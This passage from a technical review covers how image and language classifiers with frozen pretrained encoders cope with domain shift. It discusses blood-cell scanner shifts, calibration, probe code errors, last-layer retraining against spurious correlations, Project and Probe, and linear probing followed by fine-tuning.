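A side experiment in the same study works as a joint oracle test, although the researchers ran it for another purpose. They took equal numbers of each cell type from all four datasets and fitted a linear head on 70% of the images. Its accuracy on the remaining images averaged 89% over 11 encoders. Even if it made no errors on the source quarter of the data, its accuracy on the other three datasets would have been about 85%. Heads fitted on the source alone had average macro F1 scores of about 0.52, 0.56 and 0.35 on those three datasets. Although accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, they are usually close when the classes are equal in size. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the source heads.

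A linear head could also identify the dataset with 99.7% accuracy, so every encoder's features contained easily readable information about the scanner, but this did not predict which encoders would lose the most accuracy. When the researchers removed the three feature directions that best separated the datasets and refitted the source heads, macro F1 on the targets rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on the source. DINOv2-S gained 0.145, and the DinoBloom encoders gained at most 0.05. The source heads had evidently given weight to directions that hurt performance on the targets without helping on the source, which can happen when the source features barely vary along those directions.

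DinoBloom's features were stable under artificial changes to the stain colours, yet it still did badly on MLL23. Simulated shifts are therefore a poor substitute for testing on images from another laboratory.

### Confidence on new scanners

The source heads were almost perfectly calibrated on new source images, with an ECE of 0.004. On the targets, the average was 0.35, and the errors were mostly overconfident. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T chosen to make the probabilities fit labelled data. It changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Its effect depended on where the labels came from:

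| Data used to choose T | ECE on the target |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.35 |
| Source images | 0.32 |
| 4 labelled target images | 0.17 |
| 32 labelled target images | 0.09 |
| All labelled target images | 0.07 |

Source images helped little because the head was already calibrated on them, so the best temperature T was close to 1. About 30 labelled cells from a new scanner were enough to fix most of the miscalibration, but they would not fix the classification errors.

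### Overlap with the pretraining data

DinoBloom's developers pretrained it on several public blood-cell datasets, including Matek, Raabin and one listed under an anonymous name, which the researchers identified as MLL23. Of the study's datasets, only Acevedo, the source, was not in the pretraining data. DinoBloom's target scores therefore do not measure performance on unfamiliar scanners.

DinoBloom-L did poorly on MLL23 even though its pretraining data included that dataset, but DinoBloom did better than any other encoder when Acevedo was the target. This is evidence against memorised test data simply inflating the scores, although Acevedo may also just be an easier dataset.

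In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, each target dataset gained more from fine-tuning on its own cells than it did, on average, from fine-tuning on the other two. The difference was 0.13 for Matek, 0.12 for MLL23 and 0.06 for Raabin. Exposure to a dataset can therefore make an encoder look more robust than it is. The size of the effect may differ for DinoBloom, because its pretraining did not use labels and the experiment did. The effect of exposure also cannot be separated from that of the scanner using these four datasets.

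### Correcting the features without labels

A new scanner mainly shifted the average of each feature. Global re-standardisation is a simple correction that standardises the target features with the target's own statistics instead of the source's. It needs no labels but can fail if the classes are unequal.

Suppose one feature has a mean of +1 for neutrophils and −1 for lymphocytes in the source, with the threshold at 0. A new scanner adds 0.5, and 80% of the target cells are neutrophils:

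| Correction | Amount subtracted | Neutrophil mean | Lymphocyte mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Global mean | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Average of the two class means | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Subtracting the global mean puts the most common class closest to the threshold, where ordinary variation between cells will push many cells of that class over it. Subtracting the average of the class means instead removes exactly the shift that the scanner caused.

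Without labels, the class means are unknown. The study's method, class-balanced re-standardisation, estimates them from the source head's predictions. It averages the target features within each predicted class, gives these averages equal weight to obtain the mean to subtract, and divides by the standard deviation within classes. The researchers tested it on the three target datasets with six mixes of cell types each, including one similar to normal blood, with 62% neutrophils and 1% basophils. The table compares it with other methods over these 18 scenarios:

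| Method | Average change in macro F1 | Scenarios with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global re-standardisation | +0.032 | 6 |
| Information maximisation | −0.029 | 10 |
| Correcting the class proportions | −0.035 | 18 |
| Class-balanced re-standardisation | +0.059 | 0 |
| The same with true labels | +0.098 | 0 |

Global re-standardisation helped when the classes were equal, but lowered macro F1 by 0.07 on the normal-blood mix and by 0.08 with 80% neutrophils. Correcting the class proportions assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, but a new scanner changes how the classes look. Information maximisation favours confident predictions on each example and an even spread of predictions across classes, so it pushes the head away from the true proportions when the classes are uneven. Cheng and colleagues build their adaptation method around a similar objective, with extra weights intended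 to compensate for imbalance. These methods should be tested on the class mix expected in use, since a balanced test set can hide the failure.

The class-balanced version lowered macro F1 in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder and scenario, by as much as 0.09 for DinoBloom-S. It also needs the source head to be right often enough to give useful class averages, and the researchers recommend at least 32 target cells. Its average gain of 0.059 is small compared with the initial loss of about half the macro F1. Combining it with a temperature chosen on source images lowered the ECE from 0.35 to 0.25, which still left the head badly overconfident.

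### Errors in the probe itself

Features can also look bad because the code that reads them is wrong. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, examined a case of detecting epileptic seizures in EEG. Dani and Liebe (2026) had compared linear heads on frozen encoders with heads on encoders whose final block they had first trained further on unlabelled EEG. They reported that this adaptation raised AUROC by 36.2 points for the encoder BIOT and 29.5 for the encoder CBraMod.

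Johny and Sankoorikal ran the released code and found that the comparison was uneven. The linear heads used pretrained encoders, but the adaptation step started from random weights unless the user set an option that was missing from all the supplied configuration files. The linear probe for CBraMod had two further errors. It used the output of the reconstruction layer, which turns the features back into an EEG signal during pretraining, instead of the features themselves. The code also left dropout on. Dropout sets random values inside a network to zero during training to reduce overfitting, but with a frozen encoder it only adds noise to features that should be fixed.

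The table shows the AUROC of the linear head on frozen CBraMod, in percent, with each error present or fixed:

| | Dropout on | Dropout off |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Encoder output | 87.1 | 92.0 |

Together, the two errors lowered the score by 27 points. With both fixed, the frozen encoder was more accurate than the original paper's adapted encoder, which scored 83.7. When adaptation also started from the pretrained weights, it changed AUROC by 0.01 points for CBraMod and −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6). No configuration reproduced all the published scores, so the errors in the released code may not fully explain them.

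Another problem was that the test set contained only two patients. On them, a head on a BIOT encoder with random weights scored 90.1, compared with 55.0 for a head on the pretrained encoder. Over five different groups of test patients, the random encoder's lead shrank from 35 points to 2, with an interval that included a lead for either encoder. At least 14 papers have used this test protocol. It labels a window of EEG as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it, so 70 of the 114 regular test windows that contained seizure activity were mislabelled for seizure detection. Another 206 windows were overlapping extra copies cut from around the seizures.

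A poorly trained head can lower accuracy just as poor features can, so a low score can be misleading. On Siena, a second EEG dataset, adaptation appeared to improve BIOT by 9.2 points when every head used one fixed training recipe. After Johny and Sankoorikal searched 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each head, the gain fell to 1.7 points and the frozen encoder's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6.

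Simple checks can catch several of these errors before they affect a comparison. A frozen encoder should produce identical features when given the same input twice, but it will not if dropout is on. Comparing the encoder's weights with the downloaded file shows whether the code loaded them. A control with random weights can also help, because the supposedly adapted encoders in the released code scored within about two points of heads on random features.

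## Refitting the head with balanced or target data

When the oracle-head test indicates that the problem lies in the source head, a small amount of suitable data may be enough to correct it. This can be source data selected so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, or a few labelled examples from the target domain.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method for the first option, which they call deep feature reweighting:

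1. Train the whole network on the source data in the usual way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
3. From held-out labelled data, take equal numbers of examples from every group, such as waterbirds on land.
4. Fit a new linear head on this balanced set.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 56 of waterbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water, so the background matches the bird in 95% of the images. In the earlier hospital example, a feature that matched the label 95% of the time got a weight of 2.94, and one that matched it half the time got a weight of zero. In a balanced set, the background matches the bird half the time.

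Kirichenko and colleagues build the balanced set from the validation data by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. They then standardise the features and fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeat this for ten random draws and average the weights. The penalty matters on Waterbirds because they fit weights for 2,048 features from about 500 images. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

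### Whether the encoder learned the birds

Refitting can only work if the encoder represents the birds as well as the backgrounds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, starting from ImageNet weights, on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
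|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% (standard) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On images without backgrounds, the standard network recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94%.

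Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a whole image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, new weights in that layer can reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

### Accuracy after refitting

They then refitted the head on four datasets. CelebA's task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are more common in contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

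| Dataset | Original head | Refitted head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Group DRO trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the group with the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training example. Refitting the head did about as well with group labels for only the validation set, except on MultiNLI.

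The gain comes with lower accuracy on data like the source. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. A spurious feature helps as long as its correlation with the label holds, so refitting makes sense only if the correlation might not hold in the target domain.

The balanced data should also be data the encoder was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. It rose to 89.0% and 66.5% when they withheld the minority groups from the encoder's training and used them only to fit the head, possibly because encoders partly memorise their training examples, as the results of Uselis and Oh also suggested.

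### Backgrounds and texture on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted heads on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-9, a version with nine broad classes. A head fitted on ordinary images was 92% accurate on objects against a black background but 86% accurate on objects against a random background from another image. Refitting on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on both kinds of image and on objects pasted onto paintings. Adding ordinary images to the refitting set mostly preserved accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet-R, where the shift is mainly in style, refitting helped only slightly, and only with all 45,000 training images.

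Another experiment used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, which ImageNet networks usually classify by texture. The original network chose the shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its head on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the images' original textures, raised this to 34.0% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on both ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet gave 30.6% shape choices and 74.5% ImageNet accuracy, and raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%. Changing the head alone had a limited effect compared with training the whole network on the stylised images, which gave 81.4% shape choices.

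### Encoders that were not trained on the task

In the Waterbirds and CelebA results above, the encoder had first been trained on the task. Someone who takes a general encoder and never changes it is in a different position. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this case too, by fitting a head on balanced data with three kinds of ResNet-50 encoder. The last row fine-tunes the whole network on the same balanced data instead. Worst-group accuracies are in percent:

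| Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned on balanced data | 89.3 | 84.4 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet, which contains many species of bird. Training on the task added only 4 points, and a frozen ImageNet encoder did about as well as full fine-tuning on the balanced data. On CelebA, the frozen ImageNet encoder was 15 points behind the one trained on the task. ImageNet has no classes for hair colour, and CelebA's 162,770 training images are enough to learn the features from scratch. Deep feature reweighting therefore works well on an encoder that wasn't trained on the task only if its pretraining covered the relevant distinction.

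A stronger encoder can make balanced data less necessary. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations?*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) fitted ordinary linear heads on frozen encoders that had not been trained on the task, using Waterbirds' unbalanced training set without group labels. Worst-group accuracy reached 90%. Large encoders pretrained on large datasets did best, including one trained to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs. These results come from one dataset with familiar objects, and the CelebA result above suggests they may not hold everywhere.

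### Refitting on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To obtain the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into malignant images. They refitted the head on 240 images, 60 from each group. Test accuracies are in percent:

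| Group | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group before refitting. But benign lesions without a patch are the worst group after refitting, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by 13 points.

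Much of the change on images without patches may be unrelated to patches. The average accuracy of the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so refitting mostly reduced errors on malignant lesions while adding errors on benign ones. Balancing the classes would have a similar effect, since the training set had 14,445 benign images and 1,914 malignant ones. Pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion also barely changed the original head's accuracy, which suggests that patches were not the main cause of the missed cancers.

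In both classes, the refitted head was far more accurate on images with patches than on images without them. The patches therefore probably still influenced its predictions, possibly because all the patches on malignant images were pasted in and a head could learn to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues looked for this influence in maps of the image regions that raise a feature's value. Refitting set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of features that responded only to patches. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a linear head can combine several mixed features so that their responses to the patch cancel. An L1 penalty favours using few features, which makes such combinations less likely. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate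 and that results on ISIC may not extend to other datasets.

### Features that were never learned

No head can use information that the encoder has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half shows the object to classify. They trained small networks from scratch on data where the digit predicted the label perfectly, and these networks always classified by the digit when the two halves disagreed. A head refitted on balanced data still reached high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, refitting worked about as well as on a network trained on the digits alone, where it gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%.

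The car-and-truck network had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles, because the digit alone predicted the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images instead, the refitted head was nearly as accurate as a network trained only on the vehicles. A few exceptions to the correlation were enough for the encoder to learn the vehicle, the harder feature.

Refitting the head can also recover only part of the lost accuracy. In a five-class task with coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

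Theoretical work suggests when ordinary training becomes the bottleneck. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they predict the label with much less unavoidable error than the spurious features do. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small convolutional network trained on data with one stable and one spurious feature. In one example, the stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, while the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. The paper proves that the network's response to both features grows during training, but the response to the spurious feature grows faster.

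This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that the useful feature is present, but the feature may be weak. If training stops early, a refitted head has to amplify a weak feature along with its noise. Chen, Huang and colleagues also found that training with a common penalty for encouraging stable predictions mostly reuses existing features rather than creating new ones. Their remedy, FeAT, trains the encoder in rounds, each focused on the examples the current network gets wrong, while preserving what it has already learned from the others.

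*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that, after refitting, encoders from ordinary training were about as good as those from methods designed for group robustness. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect, and better choices raised worst-group accuracy to 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on FMoW. On natural datasets, worst-group accuracy after refitting also rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy. In the blood-cell study, source accuracy was a poor guide to the best encoder, but the researchers there kept the heads fitted on source data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

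### Balance explains most of the gain

Some experiments had found that refitting helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would make group labels unnecessary. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. Its first hypothesis was that the features of training images collapse onto their class means, which the majority groups dominate, while the features of held-out images do not. The measurements did not support this hypothesis, because no such collapse occurred within normal training times.

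They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for training and refitting, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the networks that were not refitted also trained on the held-out examples. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. In general, a refitted head did about as well as a whole network trained with the same balance.

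Methods that appear to work without group labels therefore balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to

exp(−γp) / n_y,

where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class and γ is a setting. Suppose γ = 4, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a typical waterbird on water and 0.10 for one on land. The second image then counts exp(4 × 0.85) ≈ 30 times as much as the first. This more than makes up for the ratio of 1,057 to 56 between the two groups.

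On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead weights each training example according to its effect on group performance. Calculating that effect takes little compute when the encoder is frozen, because only the head's parameters change.

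### Whitening before refitting

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, changed the features rather than the balance of the data. As described earlier, the L2 penalty favors high-variance directions. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the penalty for making the scores vary by a given amount is 25 times smaller when using the background direction. Whitening removes this advantage by giving both directions a variance of 1.

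Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones for heads fitted on Waterbirds' unbalanced training set. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. When Holstege and colleagues used whitening with deep feature reweighting, only Waterbirds improved significantly. Their Waterbirds validation set had just 13 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set contained 52 images. Whitening may matter most when the balanced set is this small.

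The encoders in these experiments had been fine-tuned on the task. Whitening also relies on the spurious feature lying in a high-variance direction. If it lies in a low-variance direction, a strong L2 penalty on the unprocessed features protects against it. Without data that break the correlation, it is hard to know which kind of direction the spurious feature lies in.

### Project and Probe

Balancing groups requires knowing what the spurious feature is. If that feature is unknown, or the new domain differs in several ways, one can fit the head on labelled target examples. With a handful of examples and a thousand features, however, many heads fit the examples perfectly but most of them predict poorly on other target data. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the source data to narrow the choice of heads.

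The first step, "project", finds the direction in feature space that best predicts the source labels. It then repeatedly adds the most predictive direction orthogonal to all the previous ones, until there are d directions. The second step, "probe", reduces each target example to its d coordinates along these directions and fits a linear head to those coordinates.

Suppose one feature measures the background, another measures the bird, and the remaining 1,022 are noise. In (background, bird) coordinates, the best source direction might be (0.8, 0.6), which is mostly background, and the second might be (−0.6, 0.8). If only the bird matters in the target domain, the right direction is (0, 1), which equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A head with d = 2 can represent this rule and has only two weights to fit. With d = 1, the head could only rescale the first direction, which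 mixes background and bird.

Chen, Lee and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the target loss exceeds that of the best linear head by at most

‖(I − P_d)w_T‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M,

where w_T is the best target head, P_d projects onto the d directions, M is the number of target examples, B is an upper limit on the loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the bias, the part of the best head that the chosen directions leave out. In the example it is 0.8 for d = 1 and 0 for d = 2. The second term is the variance, which grows with d. With 64 target examples, √(d/M) is 0.25 for 4 directions and 4 for all 1,024.

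A larger shift requires more directions because the best target head differs more from the best source head. In the experiments, a single direction was often best when the target resembled the source, while targets made up of minority groups from Waterbirds or CelebA needed more directions and more data.

All the encoders in these experiments were pretrained and frozen, with no training on the task. On Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of image collages and Camelyon, a pathology dataset, the researchers used 2 to 128 target examples per class. They report gains of 5 to 15% over methods such as ordinary linear probing when target data are scarce. On two further datasets they used 1 to 5 examples per class, with these accuracies in percent:

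| Dataset and method | 1 per class | 2 per class | 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, ordinary head | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| Living-17, Project and Probe | 91.2 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| FMoW, ordinary head | 17.5 | 24.0 | 35.1 |
| FMoW, Project and Probe | 20.2 | 28.7 | 37.2 |

Here the gains were between 0.4 and 4.7 points. For every method, the researchers chose the learning rate and penalty on a separate labelled validation set from the target domain, and they chose d the same way. They therefore used more target labels than the number used for fitting. Someone with only two examples per class would have to set d by judgement and might not get the same benefit.

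### How much data each method needs

| Method | Data for fitting the head | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head on a stronger encoder | Source training data | None |
| Whitening | Source training data | None |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Held-out source data | Groups, for part of the validation data |
| Deep feature reweighting | Held-out data with equal groups | Groups, for all the held-out data |
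| Project and Probe | Source data and a few target examples per class | Target classes, including a validation set |

For deep feature reweighting, the size of the smallest group matters more than the total number of images. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images but only 182 of blond men, so each balanced fit uses 728 images, 182 from each of the four groups. Labelling another thousand images at random would add only about nine blond men, so searching for the rare group is more efficient. If the available data has no examples of a group, one can create them by editing images, as Le and colleagues did, but the head should then also be tested on real examples.

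Target data should come from the domain where the classifier will be used and include every class. The experiments with Project and Probe used equal numbers of examples per class, but a random sample from a new hospital may contain hardly any cases of a rare disease. If there are no target labels, one can still correct the features with unlabelled data, as in the blood-cell study. If a head is still inaccurate after being refitted on plenty of suitable data, more labels for the head are unlikely to help, and the encoder has to change.

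## Unfreezing the encoder after fitting the head

One reason to unfreeze the encoder is that an oracle head is inaccurate even with plenty of target labels. Another is that source accuracy is already too low to be useful. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras. A linear head on CLIP features reached a macro F1 of 31.6% in-distribution and 24.7% on new cameras, while full fine-tuning reached 46.5% and 36.4%.

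Low target accuracy alone does not justify unfreezing the encoder. Zhou and colleagues tested their detectors of AI-generated images on real photographs that had only passed through an image generator's encoder and decoder. A head on DINOv3 flagged at most 8% of these reconstructions, while a detector trained on such images flagged between 68% and nearly 100%. The DINOv3 head was trained without reconstructions, so only an oracle head could show whether the features contain traces of reconstruction.

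### Why the fitted head comes first

Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which fits a linear head on the frozen features and then trains the encoder and head together from that starting point. In their linear model, the encoder's gradient is 2vrᵀX, which is proportional to the training errors r. A zero or random head starts with large errors, so the encoder changes a lot while the head is still learning. Fitting the head first removes most of the error before the encoder is trained.

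The earlier worked example needs a third coordinate to show this. Let the true rule be y = 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 1.2x₃, with one training input of length 1 on each of the first two axes and none on the third. Pretraining has found the feature direction (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), whose second coordinate should be 0.6. The table gives the prediction for an input of length 1 on each axis:

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis (no training data) |
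|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Linear probing | 1.69 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| LP-FT | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Linear probing gives a head of 2.11, a compromise between the two training axes. LP-FT starts from that head and removes the remaining errors by moving the encoder's weights by only 0.08. Fine-tuning with the head starting at zero moves them by 0.64 and ends with a head of 1.27, which is too small for the third axis.

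LP-FT cannot repair a fault that causes no error on the training data. In the earlier two-coordinate example with the wrong feature direction (0.6, 0.8), a head can fit the single training axis exactly. The training errors are then zero, so the second stage changes nothing and LP-FT keeps the wrong rule (1.6, 2.13). Fine-tuning from zero would have ended closer to the true rule.

### What the theory covers

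Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout training if the pretrained features are perfect. In that case the fitted head already fits the training data exactly, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. But linear probing alone also has zero OOD error in this case, so the result shows only that unfreezing does no harm. They could not derive an upper bound on the error for imperfect features, and the evidence there is experimental.

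*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proves that fitting the head before unfreezing the encoder has an advantage over plain fine-tuning when several clients with different labelling rules adapt a shared model to their own data. The theorem also assumes that the shared encoder is correct at the start, and it covers one gradient step after probing.

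### Results on the ten shifts

In the ten-shift experiment, LP-FT averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, higher than both fine-tuning and linear probing. The OOD accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Target set | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
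| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Four ImageNet variants, average | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

LP-FT averages nearly 10 points higher than fine-tuning across the ten sets, but only 2.7 points higher than leaving the encoder frozen. More than half of the 2.7-point gain comes from CIFAR-10.1 and STL, which share CIFAR-10 as their source. On Living-17, DomainNet, Entity-30 and FMoW, unfreezing changed OOD accuracy by a point or less.

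With CLIP encoders on Living-17, unfreezing lowered OOD accuracy from 78.6% to 77.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 87.6% to 86.1% for a vision transformer, though ID accuracy rose slightly for both. When Kumar and colleagues used target data to decide when to stop training, the transformer's deficit shrank to 0.4 points, within the margin of error, so much of the loss probably came from using source accuracy to make that decision.

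The features moved far less in LP-FT than in plain fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. On Living-17 they moved an average of 0.0011 for source images and 0.0009 for target images, nearly 20 times less. The reduction ranged from about 9 times on FMoW to about 1,000 times on DomainNet. Smaller training steps may explain some of the reduction, since LP-FT tends to work best with a lower learning rate. On ImageNet the researchers searched learning rates ten times lower for LP-FT than for plain fine-tuning.

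On Living-17, two simpler ways to protect the features beat plain fine-tuning (77.7% OOD accuracy) but not LP-FT (82.6%) or the frozen encoder (82.2%). Giving the head a learning rate ten times that of the encoder produced 80.4%, and penalising distance from the pretrained weights produced 80.0%.

### When the source data contain a shortcut

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) repeated the comparison on three of these source datasets. LP-FT beat the frozen encoder OOD on Living-17 (82.6% against 81.2%) and roughly tied with it on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10's two target sets, LP-FT averaged 86.8%, compared with 81.9% for the frozen encoder and 87.5% for plain fine-tuning. Acceptable results required learning rates as low as 0.0000003 and fixed parameters in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features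 inside the network.

LP-FT's higher accuracy did not come with better calibration. On Living-17's new subclasses, the root-mean-square calibration error was 12.6% for LP-FT, 8.8% for the frozen encoder and 7.1% for plain fine-tuning.

Their main concern is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on an easy feature and neglect a harder one. To measure it, they paired each CIFAR-10 image with a handwritten digit that matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They then tested on STL images with randomly chosen digits, where only the object helps. Accuracies are in percent:

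| Digit matches the label in | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of training images | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

When the training data contained enough exceptions to the shortcut, unfreezing the encoder improved on keeping it frozen by 5 points. With few or no exceptions, unfreezing made the network rely slightly more on the digit. Before unfreezing, someone who suspects a spurious feature should therefore add or reweight examples where that feature doesn't predict the label.

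Trivedi and colleagues also tried making the initial head more robust. One version penalises changes in the head's predictions under small, deliberately chosen perturbations of the features. Training the head this way before fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10's targets from 86.8% to 89.0% but made almost no difference on Living-17 or DomainNet.

### The size of the head, and results on language models

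Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why a fitted head protects the features. They approximate training by its first-order effect, which gives the change in an input's features as

φ_after(x) − φ_before(x) = η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) V₀ᵀ δ_i.

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the head's weight matrix, and δ_i is the correct label of training example i minus the predicted probabilities. Θ(x, x_i) describes how a training step on x_i affects the features of x. Fitting the head makes δ_i smaller, as in the linear theory, but it also makes V₀ much larger, because larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy loss.

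Doubling the head's weights doubles the feature change from a given step and quadruples the resulting change in the logits, because V₀ appears once in the formula above and twice in the encoder's effect on the logits. The features then need to move only half as far to produce the same correction to the logits. In experiments that rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost all cases. A strong L2 penalty keeps the head small, so it may let the features move more after unfreezing.

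The method was tested on RoBERTa, a language model, which was trained to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and then evaluated on three other collections. The comparison includes LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix a product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

| Method | Accuracy on Amazon (%) | Average accuracy on three targets (%) | Feature change on Amazon |
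|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 58.3 | 11.6 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 54.8 | 2.2 |

All four ways of updating the encoder beat the frozen one by about 5 points or more. LP-FT's lead over fine-tuning is smaller than the typical variation between runs, even though LP-FT moved the features about eight times less. Fitting the head before LoRA also reduced this movement but lowered average target accuracy by more than 3 points, so small feature changes do not ensure good transfer.

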